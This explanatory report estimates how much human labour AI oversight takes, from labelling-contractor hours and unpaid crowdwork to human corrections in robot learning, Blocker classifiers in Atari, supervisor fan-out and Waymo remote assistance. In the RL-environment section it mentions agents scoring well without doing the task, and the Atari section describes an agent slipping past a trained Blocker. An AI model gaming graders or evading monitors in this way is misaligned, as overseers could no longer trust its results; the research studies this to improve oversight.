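The contractors' share may change too. Mercor expects its gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs such as contractor pay, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44% of what clients pay, and an estimate that still assumed two-thirds would overstate their hours by about half.

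### Hours that nobody pays for

Dividing total pay by an hourly rate gives only the paid hours. Online workers also spend unpaid time searching for tasks, taking qualification tests, and finishing work that clients then reject. The best measurements of this time come from crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients post small tasks at a fixed price.

*Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 3,500 workers in 75 countries for the International Labour Organization. The workers reported an average of 20 minutes of unpaid activity for every hour of paid work, so a quarter of their total time was unpaid. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) measured time more directly, using a browser extension that timed 100 Mechanical Turk workers across 40,903 tasks. The median share of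 unpaid time was 33% a day, and counting it lowered the median wage to $2.83 an hour.

Unpaid working time lowers the effective hourly wage. Someone who is paid for six hours at $15 and spends three more looking for work earns $90 in nine hours, or $10 an hour. Unpaid time also raises the estimate of total hours. If a quarter to a third of working time is unpaid, total hours are 1.33 to 1.5 times the paid hours, and Mercor's 2.2 to 8.6 million hours would become about 3 to 13 million.

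That adjustment is speculative because Mercor's contractors work differently from Mechanical Turk workers. A lawyer on a month-long project at an hourly rate spends less time searching for work than someone who picks up a new task every few minutes. But a network of five million people with only a few million hours of work to share probably includes many who applied, took an assessment and were never hired. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for the specialist platforms.

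Only some unpaid time is oversight. Searching for tasks involves no judgment of an AI system, but making a label that the client rejects does, and it takes as long as making one that the client accepts. Paying by the task also moves the overhead from the client to the worker, so a company that pays a fixed price per accepted label can report an overhead factor close to 1 even though people spent just as many hours.

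Crowdwork data also give a reason to distrust averages of advertised pay. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers. The average client paid more than $11 an hour, but the median worker earned about $2 an hour because lower-paying clients posted far more of the work. If the same is true of AI training today, an average based on job advertisements would be too high, and the hours of work calculated from it would be too low.

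### How much of the work is oversight?

Some of what these companies sell is clearly oversight labour, such as comparing two answers or grading one against a rubric, but much of the recent growth is in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings for AI agents. Barber and Denain gathered information about these environments from 18 people at AI labs and start-ups. An environment might imitate a spreadsheet program or a travel site. Each task in it has an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a grader, usually automatic, that scores the result. Training then reinforces whatever the agent did in its successful attempts.

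Barber and Denain report that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing all used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments too. An environment that copies a website costs around $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000 each.

Building an imitation of Slack is ordinary software engineering, and writing a problem for an agent to solve is closer to setting an exam than to marking one. The grader is harder to classify. Like a rubric, it applies one person's judgment to every attempt, and people have to test it because agents find ways to score well without doing the task. An agent asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code in which the bug is already fixed. One founder said that ruling out such tricks takes "many many iterations". Sometimes a second person solves the task without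 help to confirm that it is possible. This testing counts as oversight, but the price of the task includes it.

Graders can be reused, so each attempt at a task takes little human time. If two-thirds of a task's price goes to people earning $100 an hour, a task priced at $200 to $2,000 represents about 1.3 to 13 hours of work. If an agent attempts the task 128 times, each attempt accounts for about 40 seconds to 6 minutes of human time, including the time spent writing the problem. The upper end is similar to the time a person needs to compare two long answers, so an expensive task only saves labour if developers use it for many attempts.

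The suppliers' accounts do not separate these kinds of work. Foody lists evaluations, training data and environments as parts of one business, and Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that had recreated hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. Scale AI reports delivering more than 150,000 hours of data to robotics customers, but that figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent judging a robot's behaviour.

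The share of labelling revenue that pays for oversight therefore can't be known from public figures. If it were a quarter, Mercor's contractors would have done between 0.5 and 2.2 million hours of oversight in the first half of 2026, and if it were three-quarters, between 1.6 and 6.5 million. No evidence supports either share. AI companies also do some of this work themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that these companies were bringing substantially more of it in-house. Suppliers' revenue doesn't include in-house work.

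### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data has become a larger expense than compute. By their calculation, the combined estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training six leading models from that year. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

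The two totals differ greatly in scope, because the computing total includes only the final training run of each released model. Developers also spend heavily beforehand on experiments, synthetic data and models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) computing costs in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. If shares like these applied to all six models, the ratio of 3.1 would fall to between 0.3 and 0.7, and labelling would have cost less than computing. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, more than twice the combined revenue of Scale and Surge.

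The revenue side includes customers who had nothing to do with the six models and work other than labelling, but leaves out in-house labelling and smaller suppliers. Zhu and Kang say that they are comparing marginal costs, meaning the extra cost of one more training run. That comparison is sensible for a company that only needs to repeat a working recipe, but it is a poor guide to what a leading developer spends overall.

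PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says that OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on acquiring training data for the year and expected the cost to fall later. That is about what its final training runs cost in 2024, and a tenth of what it spent on R&D computing that year. Training data can include licensed books and news as well as labels, so labelling may cost even less.

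Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the growth in labelling costs largely to Mercor and do not expect it to continue at that rate. But the 88-fold figure is hard to accept even for that one year, because Scale and Surge together made nearly $1.9 billion in 2024, which would mean that the whole industry earned about $21 million in 2023. Mercor was also far too small to drive the total. The Information reported that it had $10 million in gross revenue two years before its 2026 fundraising. Even the $100 million annual rate it reached later would have been only about a twentieth of the market. Zhu and Kang may have taken a simple average of each company's growth rate, which one tiny company that grew a hundredfold would dominate, but this is only a guess, since they describe a comparison of totals.

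Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 per example. MiniMax trained its M1 model on about 140,000 examples with $500,000 of computing. At $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, 28 times the cost of the computing. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that this estimate applies only if people made the examples, since a developer can also copy them from another model's answers. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for that purpose. Even $14 million would have been only a tenth of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D computing over about a year.

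Even for each additional task in an environment, computing seems to cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend around $2,400 on computing per task during training, while the task usually costs $200 to $2,000.

Kandpal and Raffel found a far higher ratio for the ordinary text from which language models first learn, most of it taken from the web for free. For 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimated the cost of paying people to write the same amount of text from scratch. They assumed that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel costs $150. The text for most models would still cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training, and for GPT-4 the ratio was 300.

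The assumptions are deliberately low and put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although its publisher spent $32 million on one edition. But the estimate is a replacement cost, and no developer would pay people to retype the web, including its spam and repetition. Kandpal and Raffel use the figure to argue that developers owe writers compensation, which is separate from how much oversight costs. At $3.85 an hour, a dataset valued at $10 billion represents 2.6 billion hours of writing, about 300 times the highest estimate of paid hours at Mercor in the first half of 2026. Hardly any of that writing was oversight, since most of the writers were not judging an AI system.

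## How many human corrections does a system need while it learns?

Annotators usually judge finished outputs, but a person can also step in to correct a robot or a game-playing agent when it goes wrong while learning. In published experiments, systems learning a single narrow task needed between 17 and a few hundred corrections. The number of corrections is a poor measure of human time, because someone may have to watch for hours between them. In one study that measured the quality of corrections, at least 30% were no better than the action the robot had chosen itself.

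### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to make a mistake before it learns to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake could injure someone. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a human could block every such mistake during training without watching forever.

At each step, the agent proposed an action while the human watched the screen. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the human replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded each situation, the proposed action, and whether the human had blocked it. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions. The Blocker then replaced the human for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed. The researchers set it to block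 too much rather than too little, since a single miss would be a catastrophe.

Two of the researchers oversaw the system themselves, in slowed-down versions of three Atari games. Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so they picked one outcome per game to treat as a catastrophe. They chose only outcomes that a last-moment change of course could prevent, so the overseers didn't have to be good at the games.

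| Game | "Catastrophe" | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so even the Road Runner result was a fiftyfold improvement. But the aim was to have none, and the first attempt at Road Runner had gone much worse. An agent can score more points in that game by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by struggling with the second. The first Blocker stopped the agent from doing this in the usual way, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait there for its enemy. The Blocker's training data probably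 contained nothing like this, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes checking their labels for the 20,000 frames and correcting mistakes before retraining the Blocker. The death rate fell by 95%, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising agents for catastrophes without blocking them, but the agents never entirely stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent seems to have forgotten how bad the outcome was after avoiding it for a while. Even after mastering the game, an agent under the Blocker's control still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 games, and the rate dropped only when the researchers switched off learning. Agents therefore need permanent monitoring, which is practical only if software does it. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one trained to seek out catastrophes,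 so developers can reuse the results of the human's 4.5 hours of work for many agents.

### Why rare failures are expensive to collect

The human has to look at every observation, including all the safe ones, until the Blocker has enough examples of catastrophes to learn from. The total time is the time per observation multiplied by the number of observations. If one observation in ρ is a catastrophe and the Blocker needs N catastrophes, the human must look at ρ × N observations. Saunders and colleagues therefore write the human time C as

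C = t × ρ × N

where t is the average time the human needs for one observation. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Each example of a catastrophe took a little over two minutes of watching to collect.

ρ was low because an untrained agent repeatedly enters the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, after about 200,000 frames, ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that already avoided the zone this well would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or 22 hours per example. The total is equivalent to about 110 days of continuous watching, or some 330 eight-hour working days.

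The Blocker's task would have been the same in both cases. An agent that rarely fails does less damage, but each example of failure takes more human time to collect. The same difficulty arises with capable models whose worst failures are rare. Even if the overseer reacted in 0.1 seconds, which Saunders and colleagues take as the lower limit for a person, the careful agent would require about 42 working days. N was also unusually favourable, since a strip at the bottom of a screen is about as simple as a forbidden outcome can be.

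Some failures are rare because they are hard to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off ledges, which are in many rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimate that an agent of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all those rooms, and that a human would need at least a year to watch it. At the 0.8 seconds per observation measured in Pong, watching every frame would take two and a half years without a break.

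Most of the proposed remedies reduce one of the factors in the formula. A classifier that learns from fewer examples would reduce N. Asking the human to explain what made an action catastrophic might also reduce N, although each label would then take longer. An agent that explores aggressively and attempts many catastrophic actions early, while the human is there to block them, would reduce ρ. An agent that learns faster in general has mixed effects, because it encounters every kind of danger sooner but also learns to avoid it sooner.

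A different approach is to let the human take breaks. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, software could call the human back when the agent is about to enter a new room. But this software must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe, and the human was there because someone had to recognise those.

The last proposal is to have the agent predict the consequences of an action before trying it. The system in *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) learns a model of its surroundings and simulates several steps ahead, while classifiers trained on human labels estimate the danger at each step. If the danger is too high, a planner replaces the next action. This can prevent accidents that a last-moment change cannot, such as a crash by a vehicle that needs several steps to brake. The original method worked on only one of five simulated tasks, the one in which the agent could stop immediately.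 The new method reduced catastrophes on all five, almost to zero on the simplest.

The human work did not become much shorter. Xu and colleagues report about 3 hours of oversight for the simpler tasks and 5 for the ones with a four-legged robot. Each label took about 0.1 seconds because the human only had to say whether the agent had hit the obstacle. At that rate, 3 hours would be enough for 108,000 labels, over five times as many as in Pong. They deliberately kept failures frequent by hiding the collision penalty from the agent during this phase and sometimes starting it next to the obstacle. Causing frequent collisions is easy in a simulation, but few people would do it with an expensive robot.

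### Who decides when the human takes over?

Blocking a robot's action gives it little information about what it should have done instead, whereas when a human takes over, the robot can record what the human did and learn to copy it.

The simplest way to teach a robot by example is to record some human demonstrations and train it to imitate them. This often fails because small errors lead the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger errors. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, collects human answers in the situations that the robot actually gets into. It works as follows:

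1. The robot learns from an initial set of demonstrations.
2. The robot and the human then share control. At each moment a weighted coin toss decides whose action the robot carries out, but the software always records what the human would have done.
3. The robot retrains on all the data so far.
4. The process repeats, with the coin weighted more and more towards the robot.

DAgger takes a lot of human labour because the human has to supply an action at every moment. The method can also make those actions worse. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues point out in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that people steer by watching how the vehicle responds, and a steering wheel that works only some of the time feels as if it has a delay. People may then overcorrect, and the robot learns from the overcorrections. In their driving simulation, DAgger's performance became unstable in later rounds, when the human was in control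 less often. They suspect that worse human actions were the cause.

In their alternative, human-gated DAgger, the human watches the car drive and takes full control when it gets into danger, until it is safe again. Only this stretch goes into the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested the methods on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each method started with 10,000 labels, where a label is the human's action at one moment, and added about 2,000 in each of five further rounds. A short test on the car produced numbers too small to prove much. The human-gated version had no collisions and never left the road, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times.

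Comparing the methods at equal numbers of labels also hides a difference in human time. With DAgger, every moment at the wheel produces a label. With the human-gated version, only takeovers do, so 2,000 labels require more watching, and the amount grows as the robot improves. The last round in fact produced fewer than 2,000 labels, because the car hardly needed help any more. This is the Pong problem again, with ρ rising as the learner gets better. (The real car needed two people, since a safety driver sat in it as well.)

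### What an interruption costs

The human can stop watching if the robot signals when it needs help. One method, SafeDAgger, trains a classifier to predict when the robot's action would differ too much from the human's. The robot hands over control when the predicted difference rises above a threshold and takes it back when the prediction falls below the same threshold. Control can pass back and forth many times in a short period.

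Each switch takes time, as Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) stress in *LazyDAgger*. The person has to stop what they are doing, perhaps walk over to the robot, and work out what is going on. They define the burden on the supervisor as

burden = L × C + D

where L is the time lost per switch, C is the number of switches and D is the number of actions the human performs, with one action as the unit of time. A supervisor who takes over 10 times for 2 actions each makes 20 switches, so the burden is 20L + 20. One who takes over twice for 10 actions each has a burden of only 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as 30 actions, the totals are 620 and 140, even though the human performs 20 actions in both cases.

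LazyDAgger reduces switching by using two thresholds. The robot hands control to the human when the predicted difference between their actions is large, and takes it back only when the actual difference has become much smaller. Hoque and colleagues tested this on a physical robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with ten trials per method. The robot succeeded in eight trials with LazyDAgger and two with SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, compared with 53 switches and 34 actions for SafeDAgger. The 32 fewer switches save more time than the 9 extra actions take if a switch takes more than 9/32, or 0.28, as long as an action, which will nearly always be true.

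In both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's eight, the robot's classifier failed to detect that the robot was about to do something very different from what the human would have done, so the robot never signalled for help. A supervisor who was watching might have stepped in. Having the robot signal for help reduces the time people spend watching, but the errors it fails to detect go uncorrected.

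### Setting a budget for interruptions

ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the supervisor choose roughly how often the robot may request help. Requests are triggered by novelty or risk. To detect novelty, five versions of the robot's control network, trained on different samples of the data, each propose an action, and strong disagreement suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. Risk is an estimate of how likely the robot is to fail from its current position. Novelty alone is not enough because a robot can still fail at a task it has done many times, such as threading a ring onto a peg.

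The supervisor enters a budget, such as 1% of time steps. The software sets the novelty threshold so that only the most novel 1% of the situations the robot has already been in would exceed it, sets the risk threshold the same way, and updates both as the robot learns. Since there is always a riskiest 1%, requests don't necessarily become rarer as the robot improves, and the supervisor may have to lower the budget. The budget applies to each trigger separately. In a simulated version of the ring task, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, a total of almost twice the 1% that the researchers had entered.

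The budget limits how often the robot hands over control, but not how long each takeover lasts. Over 10,000 steps of training on this task, ThriftyDAgger led to fewer takeovers than the human-gated method (84 compared with 124), but the human controlled the robot for longer (4,153 steps compared with 1,705). ThriftyDAgger still required less attention, because the human-gated supervisor had to watch all 10,000 steps. After training, the ThriftyDAgger robot succeeded on its own in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for the human-gated method.

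Hoque and colleagues then had ten people use each of the four methods with three simulated robots at once. If the method let the robots decide when to ask for help, participants played a card-matching game between requests. With the human-gated method, they had no game and watched the robots throughout. Attention in the table is therefore the whole session for the human-gated method and only the time spent operating a robot for the others. The last column divides average attention by the average number of completed tasks.

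| Method | Takeovers | Tasks completed | Attention (seconds) | Attention per completed task (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | 793 | 155 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 448 | 149 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 415 | 81 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 365 | 40 |

HG-DAgger and LazyDAgger had almost the same number of takeovers and completed tasks, but HG-DAgger took nearly twice as much human attention. Part of that gap is an artefact of the software, which ran more slowly when it had to show all three robots. If its sessions had been as long as those of the other methods, HG-DAgger would still have needed about 120 seconds of attention per completed task.

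Participants also rated mental demand and frustration, two of the NASA-TLX scales, from 1 to 5. Both ratings were clearly lower with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with the other two methods. People found it hard to keep track of three robots at once, and they were annoyed when SafeDAgger repeatedly requested help in what seemed to be the same situation.

The card game gives a rough idea of how much the interruptions themselves disrupted other work. Participants found 17.7 pairs with SafeDAgger and 20.9 with LazyDAgger, but they had less free time with SafeDAgger. Per minute of free time, they found about 6.4 pairs with either method, although SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often. With ThriftyDAgger, they found 7.6 per minute. Interruptions would probably do more harm to work that takes longer to resume than a card game.

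### How the price of failure changes the number of requests

A budget leaves open how much help is worth asking for. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, answer this by counting the human time that failures cost as well, since someone has to go and rescue the robot. A demonstration costs 1 unit of human time and a failure costs F units. Before each attempt, the software estimates the probability p that the robot will succeed from its starting position. Leaving aside an adjustment for uncertainty, it asks for a demonstration when

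(1 − p) × F > 1

so a robot whose failures cost 5 units asks whenever its chance of success is below 80%. The researchers tried three values of F on a simulated arm that had to push a block across a table. The table shows averages over 15 runs of 1,200 attempts, with the number of failures worked out from the total cost.

| Cost of a failure | Asks below this chance of success | Demonstrations | Failures | Total human cost |
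|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 281 | 116 | 629 |
| 5 | 80% | 332 | 98 | 820 |
| 7 | 86% | 421 | 92 | 1,067 |

When the penalty for each failure was raised, the robot asked for 140 more demonstrations and failed about 24 fewer times. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends partly on how many failures people will accept. A robot that learned only by trial and error did by far the worst. It failed about 989 times, which at 5 units per failure came to 4,947 units, six times the total with demonstrations.

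Choosing when to ask also had a total cost 8% to 14% lower than collecting all the demonstrations at the start on this task. On an easier navigation task, 130 demonstrations at the start did just as well. Rigter and colleagues ran one trial of each approach on a real robot that had to drive through a partly closed door. Both trials used 142 demonstrations in 400 attempts. The robot failed 60 times when it chose when to ask, for a total cost of 442, and 75 times when it got all its demonstrations first, for a total cost of 517. These costs are in assumed units, so they don't measure how much time people spent.

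### How good are the corrections?

Rigter and colleagues assumed that the human always succeeds, and the DAgger methods train the robot to copy whatever the human does. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested how good human corrections are. Eight people experienced in operating robots remotely supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. They controlled the arm for about 40,000 steps across the 24 runs. For each task, the researchers had separately trained a robot that performed well, and they used its estimates to judge how much closer to success each action would bring the arm.

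By this measure, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. A supervisor at 51.8% makes an average of 1.9 corrections for each one that helps, and a supervisor at 69.9% makes 1.4. These averages don't account for any harm from the other corrections.

By the end of 30.1% of takeovers, the arm was further from its goal than when the human stepped in. People did better when they demonstrated a task from the start. The arm's path then averaged 1.91 times the length of the best one, compared with 3.16 times during takeovers.

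People may be somewhat better than these results suggest. Participants steered with a handheld controller that could not rotate the gripper, and they saw the scene only through two camera views. The measure could also score a sensible action too low if it belonged to a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the left when the trained robot would grasp it from the right. But such mismatches also matter when a robot learns from a person, because even good corrections can confuse it if they follow another strategy.

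Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that participants tended to wait until the robot had stopped making progress for a while before stepping in. Simulated supervisors, which are common in this field and were used in LazyDAgger's simulations, often react to each bad action instead. When Teegavarapu's team compared six learning methods, the ranking depended on how the simulated supervisor decided to intervene. Correction counts from experiments with simulated supervisors are therefore weak evidence of how many corrections a real person would make.

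The Q-OIL method treats a correction as a hint. When a human takes over, the robot gets a small bonus for the actions taken during the takeover. This encourages it to explore similar actions, but it can still abandon the human's approach if another works better. The bonus does not extend to the moments before the takeover, because that would reward the robot for getting stuck.

The researchers tested Q-OIL on a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. The robot completed the task in 50% of test attempts, while one trained with a more conventional method never did. Training took 17 human takeovers with Q-OIL, less than half the 36 needed with the conventional method, but the human's share of control time fell by only just over a quarter, from 25.2% to 18.1%. Someone also had to stand by to take over during the rest of the training, and had to reset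 the bottle and backpack by hand after every attempt.

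## How many machines can one person supervise?

In laboratory studies, one person could keep between one and nine simulated robots busy at once, depending mostly on how long each robot could work alone. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, has about 43 vehicles for each remote assistant on duty. Assigning more machines to each person saves labour only if the unattended machines keep working properly, and supervisors are often slow to notice failures.

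### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

The standard measures come from research on human-robot interaction. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), start from the observation that a robot's performance tends to decline after its last instruction. Neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to put it right, which includes choosing the robot, understanding its situation, planning what to do and giving the command. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at once:

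fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. While it works, the person can help three other robots for 20 seconds each before returning to it, so the fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4.

A longer neglect time is not always better. A slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so it needs attention less often, but it may also get less done. Olsen and Goodrich also imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more effort than it saves.

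In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving people more robots than they could use and counting how many were active on average. Eight people at a time, each with 18 robots, raced to find ten targets in simulated mazes for cash prizes.

| Robot's ability | Fan-out, dense obstacles | Fan-out, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for its goal and stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
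| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path around obstacles it can see | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The same robot can therefore have very different fan-outs in different surroundings. Olsen and Wood introduced the races because some earlier participants, who were paid just for taking part, had not tried very hard. The results show what motivated people can do in a short contest, probably more than they could keep up for a working day.

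### Queues, lost awareness and switching

In the example with four robots, the supervisor has no spare time, and the plan works only if the robots need help one after another. In practice two will sometimes get stuck together, and one of them has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this delay to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

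Waiting time includes time spent in a queue and time when a machine needs help but the supervisor hasn't noticed. Switching between machines also makes each interaction longer. If switching adds 5 seconds to each interaction in the example, the fan-out falls from 4 to 3.4. If each robot also waits 5 seconds in a queue and 10 seconds unnoticed, the fan-out falls to 2.5.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions. Unnoticed problems caused an average delay of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues and 82 seconds for the interactions themselves. Including queues and unnoticed problems in the calculation reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four versions of the planning software people used.

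The reduction was 36% even with the most automated version, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention. However, only three people used each version, and everyone supervised four drones, so the experiment did not test how many drones one person could handle.

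Olsen and Wood found indirect evidence that switching between robots takes effort. When they made the bouncing robots faster, the average number people could keep moving fell from 4.4 to 1.6. The calculated effort per interaction also fell by 28%, although the controls were the same. Having fewer robots to monitor and switch between would explain this.

Supervisors can also underestimate a robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the human thinks it can. The first time sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times grows. Olsen and Wood had earlier measured neglect time without a user, and their estimates were much too high, partly because real users redirected robots early or gave them only short errands that seemed safe.

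### What happens as the team grows

In Crandall and Cummings's *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), twelve people used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze in eight-minute sessions. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a robot's video. The score was the number of objects fetched minus the number of robots still in the maze at the end.

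The times below are averages per robot for one cycle of help, independent work and waiting. The last three columns are calculated from them.

| Robots | Interaction (s) | Neglect (s) | Waiting (s) | Share of robot's time spent waiting | Fan-out without waiting | Fan-out with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 18% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 33% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
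| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 43% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 50% | 4.3 | 1.6 |

People fetched just under eight objects with two robots. The number of objects rose until they had six robots and then levelled off, while robot losses rose sharply as the team grew from four to six. Crandall and Cummings conclude that the best team size was between four and six, well above what the formula with waiting predicts.

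Part of the disagreement is about what fan-out means. If it is the number of robots a person can supervise without the robots performing worse, even two was arguably too many, since each spent 18% of its time waiting. But six robots that each wait 43% of the time can still fetch more objects than two that wait less. The right number depends on how much a lost robot costs. Someone who cares only about the number of objects fetched would choose six, and someone with expensive robots would choose four.

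The robots' neglect time more than doubled as the team grew, although the robots were identical. With a larger team, people had less time to redirect a robot before it reached its goal. Neglect time measured with two robots is therefore a poor predictor of how eight will perform.

Participants did not rate their workload, but the averages also give a rough idea of it. They imply that people spent 74% of their time interacting with robots when they had two and 93% when they had eight. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

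### Sharing supervisors across a fleet

With a large fleet, several supervisors can share all the robots, and software can decide which robot gets the next free person. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, compare ways of making this choice by their "return on human effort":

return on human effort = (supervisors / robots) × tasks completed / (1 + time spent helping)

The 1 only prevents division by zero. If one fleet completes 1,000 tasks with 200 units of help, and a second fleet with the same number of machines and supervisors completes 1,200 tasks with 120 units, the second fleet's return is about twice as high.

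The method that did best sends people first to robots that are stuck, then to robots in unfamiliar situations, and then to robots that seem likely to get stuck. At the start of training, though, it leaves stuck robots where they are, because a robot that can't yet do the task would soon get stuck again. Supervisors instead demonstrate the task on the other robots. All the robots learn from these demonstrations, so they need help less often later.

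Hoque and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, and the return was up to 8.8 times as high as with other methods. The advantage was smaller when the robots had to turn a cube in one hand, possibly because they were so bad at this task that they usually dropped the cube again after being rescued. The advantage was also small in a test with four real robot arms and two people. People often chose arbitrarily between equally good moves, which made the robots uncertain in situations where they didn't need help.

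The simulation does not show that one person can supervise ten robots, because its supervisors were trained software. Hoque and colleagues also assumed that these supervisors always knew what was happening and could switch between robots instantly, which removes most of the delays that Cummings and Mitchell measured. The return on human effort counts only the time spent helping, but an employer also has to pay supervisors while they wait.

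### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Robotaxi companies employ people to help vehicles remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, or about 290 people working 40 hours each. Waymo's vehicles provide over 400,000 rides and drive over four million miles a week, which works out to about 1.8 minutes of paid time per ride, or an hour for every 340 miles.

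The ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant counts the whole fleet, including any vehicles parked or charging, so the number of moving vehicles per assistant is lower. The ratio also counts only remote assistance staff. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), these include a US emergency team that responds to collisions and arranges towing, but not the people who do the towing. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, so hourly labour costs probably vary a good deal within the team.

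One assistant can cover so many vehicles partly because the job is to give advice. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the vehicles can reject an assistant's suggestions. Assistants can have a stopped vehicle moved in rare circumstances, but Waymo told Congress they had never done so on US roads outside training or testing.

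Much less is known about how often the vehicles request help. US Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, as part of an investigation. They refused to disclose the number of interventions, according to techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026). Waymo's staffing gives only an upper limit on the amount of help. If all 70 assistants were busy all the time, each vehicle in the fleet would get an average of 84 seconds of help an hour, which could be one long request or a dozen short ones.

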